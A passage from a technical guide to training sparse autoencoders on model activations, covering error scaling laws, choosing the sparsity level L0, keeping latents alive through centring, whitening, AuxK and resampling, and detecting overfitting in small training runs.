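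For a small run, you can choose between JumpReLU and BatchTopK by which is easier to train. BatchTopK has no thresholds to learn and reaches its target L0 without tuning, which matters more than a small difference in reconstruction at the same L0.

### How width and L0 affect the error

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the normalised error of a TopK SAE from its width n and its number of active latents k:

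L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second depends only on k, so it sets a floor on reconstruction error that widening the dictionary cannot lower. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made the fit much better. The floor may exist because activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

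For a dictionary of 131,072 latents with k = 32, ln n is 11.78 and ln k is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 1.72, or about −1.51, and the second is about −1.61, so the predicted error is 0.220 + 0.199, or about 0.42. The same calculation gives the other two columns below.

| | 131,072 latents, k = 32 | 131,072 latents, k = 64 | 524,288 latents, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that shrinks with width | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.176 |
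| Floor | 0.199 | 0.188 | 0.199 |
| Predicted error | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Doubling k lowers the predicted error by about as much as quadrupling the width. Width also helps more when k is larger, because of the product term −0.042 ln k ln n. Doubling the width cuts the part of the error that shrinks with width by about 11% at k = 32 and 12% at k = 64. If the formula still holds for a dictionary as narrow as 4,096 latents, it predicts that raising k from 32 to 64 lowers the error from 0.59 to 0.55.

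The formula describes only SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations taken five-sixths of the way through the network. An SAE trained on limited data may stop well short of convergence and have a higher error. The constants also depend on the subject model, because larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The value of k must be small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. Most of the published coefficients have only two significant figures, so even the second decimal of a prediction is uncertain. For a small run, the formula is a reliable guide to the direction of the effects it describes, but not to the predicted values.

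Gao and colleagues also warn that a wider dictionary has an unfair advantage when reconstruction errors are compared. Identifying one latent takes 17 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 and 19 bits in one of 524,288, so a wider SAE can pass more information from encoder to decoder even at the same L0.

### Why a better trade-off can come with worse features

The clearest examples involve pairs of features where one implies the other, as "pig" implies "mammal". A correct SAE would activate both latents on a pig. An SAE trained to be sparse can activate only the "pig" latent by adding the "mammal" direction to it. The "mammal" latent then fires on every mammal except pigs. This is called absorption, and it does not worsen reconstruction.

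Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent it. Their latents come in nested groups, for example the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the "mammal" latent is among the first 128 and the "pig" latent is not, the smallest group can represent that a pig is a mammal only by activating the "mammal" latent. The full dictionary's reconstruction is worse because training also optimizes the reconstructions from the smaller groups.

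Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs on eight measures, covering reconstruction, automated ratings of interpretability, and several tests of whether individual latents correspond to known concepts. For L0 values from about 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight, including absorption, although they reconstructed less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. Matryoshka SAEs also had no advantage in Pythia-160M on a test that removes an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, perhaps because such a small model represents these concepts poorly.

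Such tests cover only the few concepts researchers have labels for, and their scores are noisy. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't directly count how many an SAE has found.

### SynthSAEBench and its known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by training SAEs on artificial activations. Each activation is a 768-dimensional sum of features drawn from a list of 16,384, with an average of 34 present at once. Because the benchmark generates the data, the true features are known, and every latent can be compared with them.

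The features share several properties that make real features difficult to separate. Their specified frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog" and "dog" requires "animal". Siblings exclude one another. There are also weak correlations across the whole list. The features' directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour.

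The standard test trains an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. The SAE has a quarter as many latents as there are features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features. The benchmark pairs latents with features and reports the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It also computes an F1 score for how well each latent detects its closest feature.

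With five random seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for both direction and detection, despite poor reconstruction. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The SAEs were trained without labels, but the classifiers' score shows that the activations contain enough information to do better than any of the SAEs did.

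At a higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent. At an L0 of 15, some latents died, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite result to Matryoshka SAEs, with the best reconstruction but poor scores for their latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its k latents one at a time rather than all at once. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the step on what remains. This makes it more flexible than an ordinary encoder, but it can also reduce the error by using latents whose features are absent. Suppose the remainder belongs to a feature that has no latent. If a latent for an unrelated feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the remainder, subtracting its contribution removes 0.15², or about 2%, of the squared error. At a similarity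 of 0.3, it removes 9%.

*SynthSAEBench* tested this explanation by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, which forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but their latents matched the true features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. Bricken and colleagues had worried that stronger algorithms might find structure that the subject model could not use. The synthetic result is a slightly different failure, but it is another reason to keep the encoder simple.

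The benchmark is lenient in one respect, because every feature is a fixed direction by construction. Designs that fail on it are unlikely to do well on a language model, but designs that succeed may not do well either. The exact scores also depend on guesses about how much correlation, hierarchy and overlap real models have. The ranking is more robust, since Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction under different correlations, frequencies and tree depths.

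### What happens when L0 is too low

In *SynthSAEBench*, the dictionary is too narrow to hold every feature, so some features mix at any L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso isolated the effect of L0 with toy data that had as many features as the SAE had latents.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment, each of five perpendicular features is present 40% of the time, so an average input contains two. One of them, feature 0, is positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of feature 0's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative component of feature 0, and when there was no correlation they stayed correct. They suggest that in a language model, a latent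 for French poetry could end up with a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

This mixing lowers the squared error. In an example from their proof, 40% of inputs contain feature 1 alone, 40% contain features 1 and 2 together, and the rest contain neither. Both features have strength 1, and only one latent may fire per input. If that latent points along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average error of 0.4. If it points along a mixture of 60% feature 1 and 40% feature 2, the errors in the two groups are 0.31 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.15. If the SAE instead keeps this latent on feature 1 and points its other latent halfway between the features, it reconstructs both groups perfectly, although neither latent represents feature 2 alone.

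The pressure exists with any number of features. Suppose features i and j are both present at strength 1, but only latent i is selected, which leaves an error of 1. Tilting latent i by adding a tenth of feature j's direction reduces that error to 0.80. On inputs that contain feature i without feature j, the tilt causes an error of only 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless inputs with feature i alone are about 20 times as common as inputs with both, and even then a smaller tilt would lower it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it.

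The proof matches only some of the experimental results. It covers SAEs without offsets and predicts a tilt towards any feature that is sometimes left out, whatever the correlation, but the trained SAEs tilted away from negatively correlated features and showed no tilt for uncorrelated ones. The likely reason is the decoder offset b, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents then need to correct only for inputs where that feature is more or less common than average, which is what a correlation measures.

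A larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, shows how this affects the usual plots of sparsity against reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower error at equal sparsity would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. This is a stronger objection than the one from Matryoshka SAEs, because here the SAE with the worse trade-off is known to have the correct dictionary.

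Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but less of it. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. The damage from a low L0 was also harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but when L0 was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting too high and coming down is therefore the safer choice when the right value is uncertain.

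### Finding the right L0 without knowing the features

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this into a measure that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i ≠ j

If the features are perpendicular and the latents learn them correctly, c is zero. If every latent has a component of 0.3 along one shared feature, each pair has a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the toy data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

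They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, using layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. To check the measure, they used more than 100 classification tasks in which the classifier is given only a few latents. On both models, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers did best at about the same L0. The curve for Llama had a clear minimum, but the curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so there c could be used to detect an L0 that was too low but not to find the best one.

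At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where the SAEs trained on a billion tokens, c was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also performed much better when L0 was too high, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. BatchTopK uses a single threshold, and an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some of its latents but too low for others. L0 had only a modest effect on classification, with F1 staying roughly between 0.78 and 0.84 across the sweep.

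Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training, guided by changes in c. This worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. For a small run, it is better to train several separate SAEs, which takes little compute when each one trains on little data.

### Are most SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. Most of the public SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have a reported L0 below 100. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250.

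The survey shows how sparse public SAEs are, but whether they are too sparse depends on the right L0 for each one. The estimate of the right L0 comes from a few layers of two small language models, at one width, while the listed SAEs vary in both subject model and width. Width affects the best L0 even in the toy data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features. *SynthSAEBench* fits this pattern, since an L0 of about 25 suited most of its SAEs although 34 features were present on average.

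The best L0 also depends on what the SAE is for. Before *Sparse but Wrong*, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs at the same layer, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and recommended an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. SAEs with an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, did better on two tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict in GPT-2 small. Simple explanations based on token patterns fitted the latents best when k was small, while the score for detecting known concepts rose with k and then fell.

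Together, these results support the claim that the best L0 is rarely the lowest one that still reconstructs acceptably, and that SAEs with an L0 of 20 or 30 on models of this size probably mix some features. But the evidence for an L0 of 200 as a general target is thin, because it comes mainly from classification tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on their own version of such tasks differed little between sparsity levels.

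For a small run, it is sensible to train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing methods. A dictionary of a few thousand latents should need a lower L0 than the 32,768-latent dictionaries that did best near 200. The measure c can be used to rule out values on the steep part of its curve, and labelled examples of a relevant concept, if available, can help choose among the rest. Reconstruction error cannot identify the best L0, because it keeps falling as L0 rises, and mixing features lowers it when L0 is too low.

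### Changing k after training

Training one SAE and varying k afterwards would save work. Gao and colleagues tested this by running trained TopK SAEs with a different number of active latents than in training. Reconstruction error rose gradually when they used fewer latents, as expected if the strongest latents carry most of the information. The error kept falling when they used slightly more latents but rose substantially when they used many more, although the harm to the subject model's predictions was milder. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to the value of k.

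This happens because, with k = 32, the latents ranked 33rd and below on a token get no gradient from that token, so training does not fit their pre-activations to the error the first 32 leave. Raising k to 128 after training adds 96 contributions that were not fitted to that remaining error. Unlike overfitting to the training data, this would happen even with unlimited tokens, and a test on held-out data will detect it only if the test also changes k.

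Multi-TopK, the sum of two TopK losses mentioned earlier in connection with fixed thresholds, largely solves the problem:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the squared error when k latents are active. With k = 32, the second term measures the error with 128 latents active, so those ranked 33rd to 128th learn to reduce the error left by the first 32. The second term has a smaller weight, so training still prioritizes the first 32. After this training, error kept falling as Gao and colleagues raised k at test time, across the whole range they tried. At the original k, error was slightly higher than with plain TopK.

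Multi-TopK is useful when the number of active latents will vary after training, for instance when a fixed threshold replaces TopK. If the SAE will always run at its training k, plain TopK reconstructs a little better. Raising k after training does not fix an SAE trained with too low an L0, because the decoder stays the same and any latents that have mixed several features still point in the wrong directions.

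## Keeping latents alive

Since dead latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, the remedy that takes the least compute is to prepare the activations and initial weights so that most latents can fire from the first step. Resets and extra losses can revive latents later, but they need training time that a small run lacks. Their published settings assume much longer runs, and some have no effect in a short one.

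### Centring the activations

The mean of a subject model's activations is rarely zero. Write μ for that mean and w for a latent's encoder row. If both offsets start at zero, the latent's pre-activation is a constant plus a part that varies with the token:

u = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

A large negative constant keeps u below zero on every token. A small positive constant can keep the latent out of the top k, because other latents have larger constants. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) attributes both causes of death to a high γ, which is the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations.

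Centring removes the constant, either by subtracting μ from every activation or by starting the shared offset b at μ, which has the same effect on the starting pre-activations. It cut the share of latents dead before training from 83% to almost none in ESM3, a protein language model, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The benefit lasted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of a run without centring, about 25% with AuxK but no centring, and almost none with centring.

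Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 known protein concepts had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7.

| Width | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192. This result comes from one layer of a model with severe outliers, and a language model may gain much less. Centring barely changed death rates in GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

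Stevens's *Training SAEs*, a page of practical advice, recommends starting b at zero and letting the SAE learn the mean. That is reasonable for a long run on activations with a small mean. On synthetic data with γ up to 5, b moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. But in three real models with large means, it had moved less than 0.3% of the way after 100,000 steps, or about 410 million tokens. At the same batch size, ten million tokens allow only about 2,440 steps. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0001, each entry of b could then move by roughly 0.24 at most, so a small run should start b at the mean.

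A few extreme tokens can distort the mean. If 99 tokens have the value 1 and one has the value 1,000, the mean is about 11, while the median is 1. Simon and colleagues therefore centre the activations on their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This made little difference in 15 of their 19 models but a large one in the other four. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, a text encoder, before training, 55% of latents were dead without centring, 89% with centring on the mean and none with centring on the geometric median. They calculated the geometric median from only 500 tokens, so the method can be used with limited data.

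Centring also helps JumpReLU. In DINOv2-L, an image model, it reduced dead latents from 63% to zero after 100,000 steps. Centring also reduced them to zero in AlphaFold3, but that result means little because the SAE missed its sparsity target, with L0 ending above 640 instead of 64.

### Whitening and low-rank activations

Some latents stay dead after centring because most of the variance lies along a few directions. Latents aligned with those directions have the most variable pre-activations and take most of the places in the top k. Effective rank measures this concentration. Let pⱼ be the share of variance along the j-th principal component, one of the perpendicular directions that statisticians use to break down the variance of a dataset. Then:

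effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

PCA whitening gives every direction the same variance. It projects each centred activation onto the principal components qⱼ and divides by the standard deviation sⱼ along each:

x′ⱼ = (x − μ)·qⱼ / sⱼ

Simon and colleagues compared the options before training, with 8,192 latents and k = 64. The table gives the percentage of dead latents at each model's worst layer, except for AlphaFold3, where they tested only one layer. Evo1 is a model of DNA sequences.

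| Model | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 | 0.07 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0 |
| ESM3 | 1.44 | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0 |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pythia-70M | 37.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 45.5 | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |

They advise centring alone unless the effective rank, measured after normalising each token, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. For a model with 768 dimensions, the cut-off is about 15.

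A drawback of whitening is that it gives every direction equal weight in the loss, even if one had a thousand times the variance of another. The SAE therefore uses capacity on directions that may hold little of interest. Full whitening sets every variance to 1, but partial whitening may be enough. On Evo1, raising each variance to the power 0.4 left no latents dead.

Active Subspace Initialization projects the starting encoder and decoder directions onto the top principal components of the activations, so every latent starts in the part of the space where the data varies. It doesn't change the activations or the loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* after finding that public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B had more dead latents where the activations had lower effective rank. The affected SAEs were those for attention outputs at every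 layer and for MLP outputs at the last two layers.

The default keeps 768 components, which suits attention outputs with effective ranks of 1,000 to 2,400. It barely helped in the layers where Simon and colleagues still found many dead latents after centring, which had effective ranks of only 3 to 31. On Evo1, the death rate was low only with one or two components, but the whole dictionary then starts on a line or a plane. The method is therefore reasonable for attention outputs, and whitening for more extreme cases.

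### Starting weights, offsets and thresholds

The standard starting point for the weights is a decoder with random columns of length one and an encoder that is its transpose:

E = Dᵀ at step 0

Training then changes the encoder and decoder separately. Starting them with matching directions probably helps because of how gradient descent treats a latent that increases the error. If a latent's encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, it may fire on a token even though its decoder column points away from the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. Gradient descent then lowers its pre-activation and may push it out of the top k permanently. If the directions match, the latent first fires on tokens whose activations resemble its decoder column, so it tends to reduce the error from the start.

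Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with two million latents and k = 32. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died and reconstruction was substantially worse. Most of the improvement came from combining the transposed start with AuxK. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. With both, 7% of latents were dead at the end of training when they used 16 million latents.

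Another option is to start latents near real activations. Stevens describes a recipe from Anthropic that mixes a random centred activation with a random vector r:

w = p(x − μ) + (1 − p)r

Anthropic suggests p = 0.8 for SAEs, and the decoder again starts as the transpose of the encoder. Stevens reports that this works but gives no measurements. In a small run, there is also a risk that latents will stay close to the particular tokens they started from.

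For JumpReLU, the encoder offsets c and the thresholds together decide how often each latent fires at first. A small run can use Conerly and colleagues' idea of a set starting rate, but with far fewer than their 10,000 latents per token. Suppose 400 latents out of 4,096 should fire per token, or 9.8% of the dictionary. If a latent's centred pre-activation is roughly normal with standard deviation s, it exceeds 1.3s on about that share of tokens. The starting offset is then:

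c = θ − 1.3s

The figure of 400 is an illustration, not a tested setting. This method also compensates for most of the effect of a nonzero mean, because each latent gets its own offset.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Resampling replaces the weights of dead latents at set points in training. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. They measured the loss on a random set of inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with

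probability of drawing x ∝ (loss on x)²

An input with three times the loss of another is thus nine times as likely to be drawn. The drawn input, scaled to unit length, becomes the latent's decoder column. The encoder row points in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder rows. The latent's bias is set to zero, and the optimiser state for those weights is reset.

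Resampling can reset a dead latent no matter how negative its pre-activation was. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, and those baselines generally ended with no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. But the schedule Bricken and colleagues published is too slow for small runs, because at their batch size the first reset comes after 205 million tokens.

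Ghost gradients, also from Anthropic, give dead latents a gradient at every step. The method replaces the ReLU of each dead latent with an exponential and asks the dead latents to reconstruct the main SAE's error r = x − x̂:

r̂ = s Σ exp(uᵢ) dᵢ, summed over dead latents

ghost loss = a‖r − r̂‖²

The factor s scales r̂ to half the norm of r, and the factor a scales the ghost loss to equal the main loss. Both factors are treated as constants during backpropagation.

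An exponential is never zero, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation u gets some gradient, but at u = −10, exp(u) is only 0.00005. Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients partly helped on some models when a strong L1 penalty had killed latents during training, but not when a large mean had killed them. They suspect the exponential is the reason.

The optimiser can also kill a latent that has just revived. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which shrinks towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first new gradient produces an update of about three times the learning rate (0.1/√0.001), and momentum keeps pushing the weights in the same direction over the following steps. Simon and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues substantially reduced such deaths with SparseAdam, which updates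 its running averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient.

### AuxK

AuxK also trains dead latents on the main SAE's error, but selects the dead latents with the k_aux largest pre-activations on each token:

r̂ = Σ uᵢdᵢ, summed over those latents

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²

The usual settings are α = 1/32, a k_aux near half the number of dimensions (512 for GPT-2 small) and a window of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to α or k_aux and that AuxK increased compute by only about 10%. They normalised the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training.

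AuxK keeps a ReLU on the dead latents, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token still gets no gradient. Yet Simon and colleagues found fewer such latents in runs with AuxK. In their explanation, when the activations have a large mean, the latents best aligned with the mean fire on every token and learn to reconstruct it. These latents' activations then shrink and the top-k cut-off falls, which lets other latents in, but the same downward pressure pushes some latents below zero. AuxK gives a gradient to latents that are positive but outside the top k, which helps them stay above zero.

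On synthetic data with γ = 20, one latent fell below zero for every two that entered the top k during this phase. AuxK prevented nearly all of these deaths. At γ = 30, about as many latents fell below zero as entered the top k, with or without AuxK. Latents that started below zero recovered only as b moved towards the mean, and AuxK did not make b move faster. In a separate synthetic run at γ = 40, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero, but only after about 800,000 steps, or 3.3 billion samples. Small runs are too short for that, so AuxK cannot replace centring in them.

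### The pre-activation loss

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe uses a different extra loss, which acts on every latent below its threshold:

λ_P Σ max(0, θᵢ − uᵢ) × length of dᵢ

The default λ_P is 0.000003. For a latent that doesn't fire, the gradient with respect to its pre-activation is −λ_P times the length of its decoder column, however far the pre-activation is below the threshold. The loss can therefore raise the pre-activations of latents that AuxK cannot reach. A tiny coefficient is enough because Adam rescales gradients, and a dead latent receives no other gradient.

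However, the push does not depend on the reconstruction error. It makes a latent fire on some inputs, and training on the main loss must then make that latent useful. The push is also slow. Ten million tokens provide 305 steps, which at a learning rate of 0.0002 can raise an offset by only about 0.06, compared with a starting threshold of 1.1. Changes to the encoder row may add to this, but good starting offsets matter more in a run of that length.

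### Results on smaller datasets

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs for medical search. Each activation was an embedding, a single vector summarising a whole text, and the corpus had about 245,000 texts. With embeddings from Google's Gemini model, a width of 9,216 and no AuxK, an average of 2,713 latents were dead at k = 64 and 1,296 at k = 128. AuxK cut these numbers to 38 and 184. The results varied a lot across three random seeds, but by far less than the reduction. Raising k to 256 without AuxK also helped, leaving 374 dead.

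*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) reports that SAEs with a low k needed much more data to recover their dead latents, especially at large widths, and that some of the sparsest never fully did. The SAEs were trained on activations from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with k from 16 to 256 and widths from 2,048 to 16,384. All of them used AuxK, and none of the 2.39 billion activations were repeated.

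This may be because a revived latent gets far fewer examples to train on when k is small and the dictionary is wide. The average latent fires on a fraction k/n of inputs, where n is the width. That is one input in 8 at k = 256 and a width of 2,048, but one in 1,024 at k = 16 and a width of 16,384. A small run with many dead latents may therefore do better with a larger k or a narrower dictionary than with a stronger revival loss.

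### The window trap

AuxK acts only on latents that the training code has marked as dead. The code marks a latent when the number of tokens since it last fired passes a set window. If the window is ten million tokens and the run is only five million, no latent is ever marked, so AuxK never supplies a gradient. If the progress log uses the same count, it will also show no dead latents, even if most of the dictionary has never fired.

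A slightly longer run doesn't solve the problem. AuxK can act on a latent that is dead from the start only during the last 1 − W/T of the run, where W is the window and T is the total number of tokens processed, counting repeats. At 12 million tokens with the usual window, that is the last 17%.

Scaling the window in proportion to the run makes it too short. The ten-million-token window was 0.025% of Gao and colleagues' largest run, and the same share of a five-million-token run is 1,250 tokens, less than a typical batch. The window must also be long enough for rare but healthy latents to fire within it. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability f, the probability that it never fires in a window of W tokens is about exp(−fW). The table applies this to a run of five million tokens.

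| Window, tokens | Share of run in which AuxK can act | Chance of marking a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98% | 37% |
| 250,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | less than 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | none |

A window of 250,000 to 500,000 tokens is a sensible choice. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 even for runs of 410 million tokens. Marking a healthy latent as dead by mistake does limited harm, since the AuxK loss has a small weight and the mark is removed when the latent next fires.

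When training passes over the data many times, one full pass is a natural window for counting a latent as dead. Bouchacourt and Brison used it in runs of 100 passes. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used it in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They ended with no dead latents, but they had also centred the embeddings, so AuxK may not be the only reason. In a single-pass run, a one-pass window is useless for the same reason as a ten-million-token window.

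Before using a training library, it helps to check that the auxiliary loss has a nonzero coefficient, what the window's default value is, and whether the window counts tokens or steps. A window of 1,000 steps, for example, is 4.1 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096 but only 0.5 million at 512. After training, dead latents should be counted separately on held-out data. In Simon and colleagues' models, the measured death rate levelled off at about 100,000 held-out examples.

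### Are revived latents useful?

A revival method counts as successful if latents fire, whether or not they represent anything. In the medical search SAEs, AuxK revived more than 2,600 latents at k = 64, but search did not improve. Bouchacourt and Brison compared search results with and without AuxK on five datasets outside the training domain, at two values of k. Seven of the ten comparisons showed no clear difference, and in the other three, results were worse with AuxK. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale of ranking quality. On the training domain, performance stayed about the same. Search quality is an indirect test, since a latent could represent a real property of the texts that doesn't help rank them.

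The ESM3 results also show that reducing dead latents can make the remaining latents worse. Normalising each activation's length and scale reduced dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE then captured fewer protein concepts than one trained on untreated activations, which had about 75% dead. Centring the activations reduced dead latents and increased the number of concepts captured, so how a method keeps latents alive seems to matter as much as how many survive.

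Even with centring, many live latents may be of little use. Simon and colleagues used a separate protein model to score how similar the inputs that most strongly activated each ESM3 latent were to one another. About 5,000 of the 8,192 centred latents scored above zero, against about 1,500 uncentred ones. If nearly all the centred latents were alive, as in the training run described earlier, about 3,000 fired but showed no pattern that this test could detect.

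These comparisons are between whole dictionaries, so they cannot show whether revived latents differ from those that were never dead. There is reason to expect a difference, because AuxK trains dead latents on whatever the main SAE failed to reconstruct, and in a small dataset that may include much that is peculiar to the sample. Researchers can test this by recording which latents are marked dead during training and later fire again, then comparing their top examples and their contribution to reconstruction on held-out data with those of latents that fired throughout.

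## How much data is enough, and how overfitting shows

Even if every latent is alive, a small run may not have enough data for each one to learn a real feature. People tend to call the result overfitting, a term that covers four failures that need different tests.

| Failure | Test | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | Measure error on training and held-out data throughout the run | Held-out error rises while training error falls |
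| Unfinished training | Continue training on the same data | Held-out error keeps falling |
| Latents fitted to accidents of the sample | Measure how much each latent reduces the error on each set | A latent helps much more on training data than on held-out data |
| Dependence on the random start | Retrain on the same data with a new seed | Similar error, different latents |

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to explain why more data fixes only some of these problems. It compares an SAE trained on all the data with one trained on a random fraction, and gives conditions under which their latents converge as the amount of data grows without limit. Both runs must minimise the same loss. The average loss on the sample must approach the average over all possible data, a condition that fails in ordinary overfitting and when latents fit accidents of the sample. Training must also get close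 to the lowest achievable loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, may achieve that loss. If several dictionaries do equally well, the random start can determine which one training finds, however much data there is. The theorem doesn't give the number of tokens needed.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty as a factorisation problem. They write the activations of N tokens as a matrix X = HV, where the rows of V are features and H holds their strengths on each token. Many pairs of H and V can give the same X. For example, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, no number of tokens can separate them.

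Held-out error can't detect this kind of failure. Li trained SAEs from six seeds, plus two runs that shared a starting point but saw the data in different orders. Across the eight runs, unexplained variance at layer 3 ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094 on held-out text. Yet a map of how latents at one layer affect those at the next lost much of its content when Li transferred it between seeds and kept only the latents that each SAE had selected.

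### Why ordinary overfitting is rare in large runs

A language model can produce new activations as long as it has new text. If training uses each activation once, the SAE computes its loss on every batch before learning from it, so the training loss measures performance on new data. MacMillan and Ouellette call the same curve validation error in one place and training loss in another, but they never reused an activation, so the two should be nearly equal.

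The amount of data is also large compared with the number of weights. An SAE with n latents has about 2nd weights for activations with d dimensions, while T activations contain Td numbers. The ratio of weights to data is therefore

2nd / Td = 2n/T

A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents has 0.007% as many parameters as there are activation values in 500 million training tokens, and 0.7% as many at five million tokens. The ratio is 16% for the widest dictionary that O'Neill and colleagues trained on computer science abstracts, with 12,288 latents and 153,000 embeddings. A dictionary of 524,288 latents reaches about the same ratio at 6.5 million tokens. Ordinary overfitting therefore becomes a concern with small corpora and very wide dictionaries, especially when training makes many passes over the data.

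In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found that producing activations for a million tokens with Mistral-7B, an open language model, took about 25 times as long as the training computations on them, for an SAE variant that groups its latents. They ran the whole model to get activations from layer 8, so stopping at that layer would narrow the gap, but storing and reusing activations can still save most of a run's computing time.

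Few studies report both training and held-out error over many passes through the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes training on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, with larger dictionaries taking longer to converge. Three passes are too few to show where overfitting would begin.
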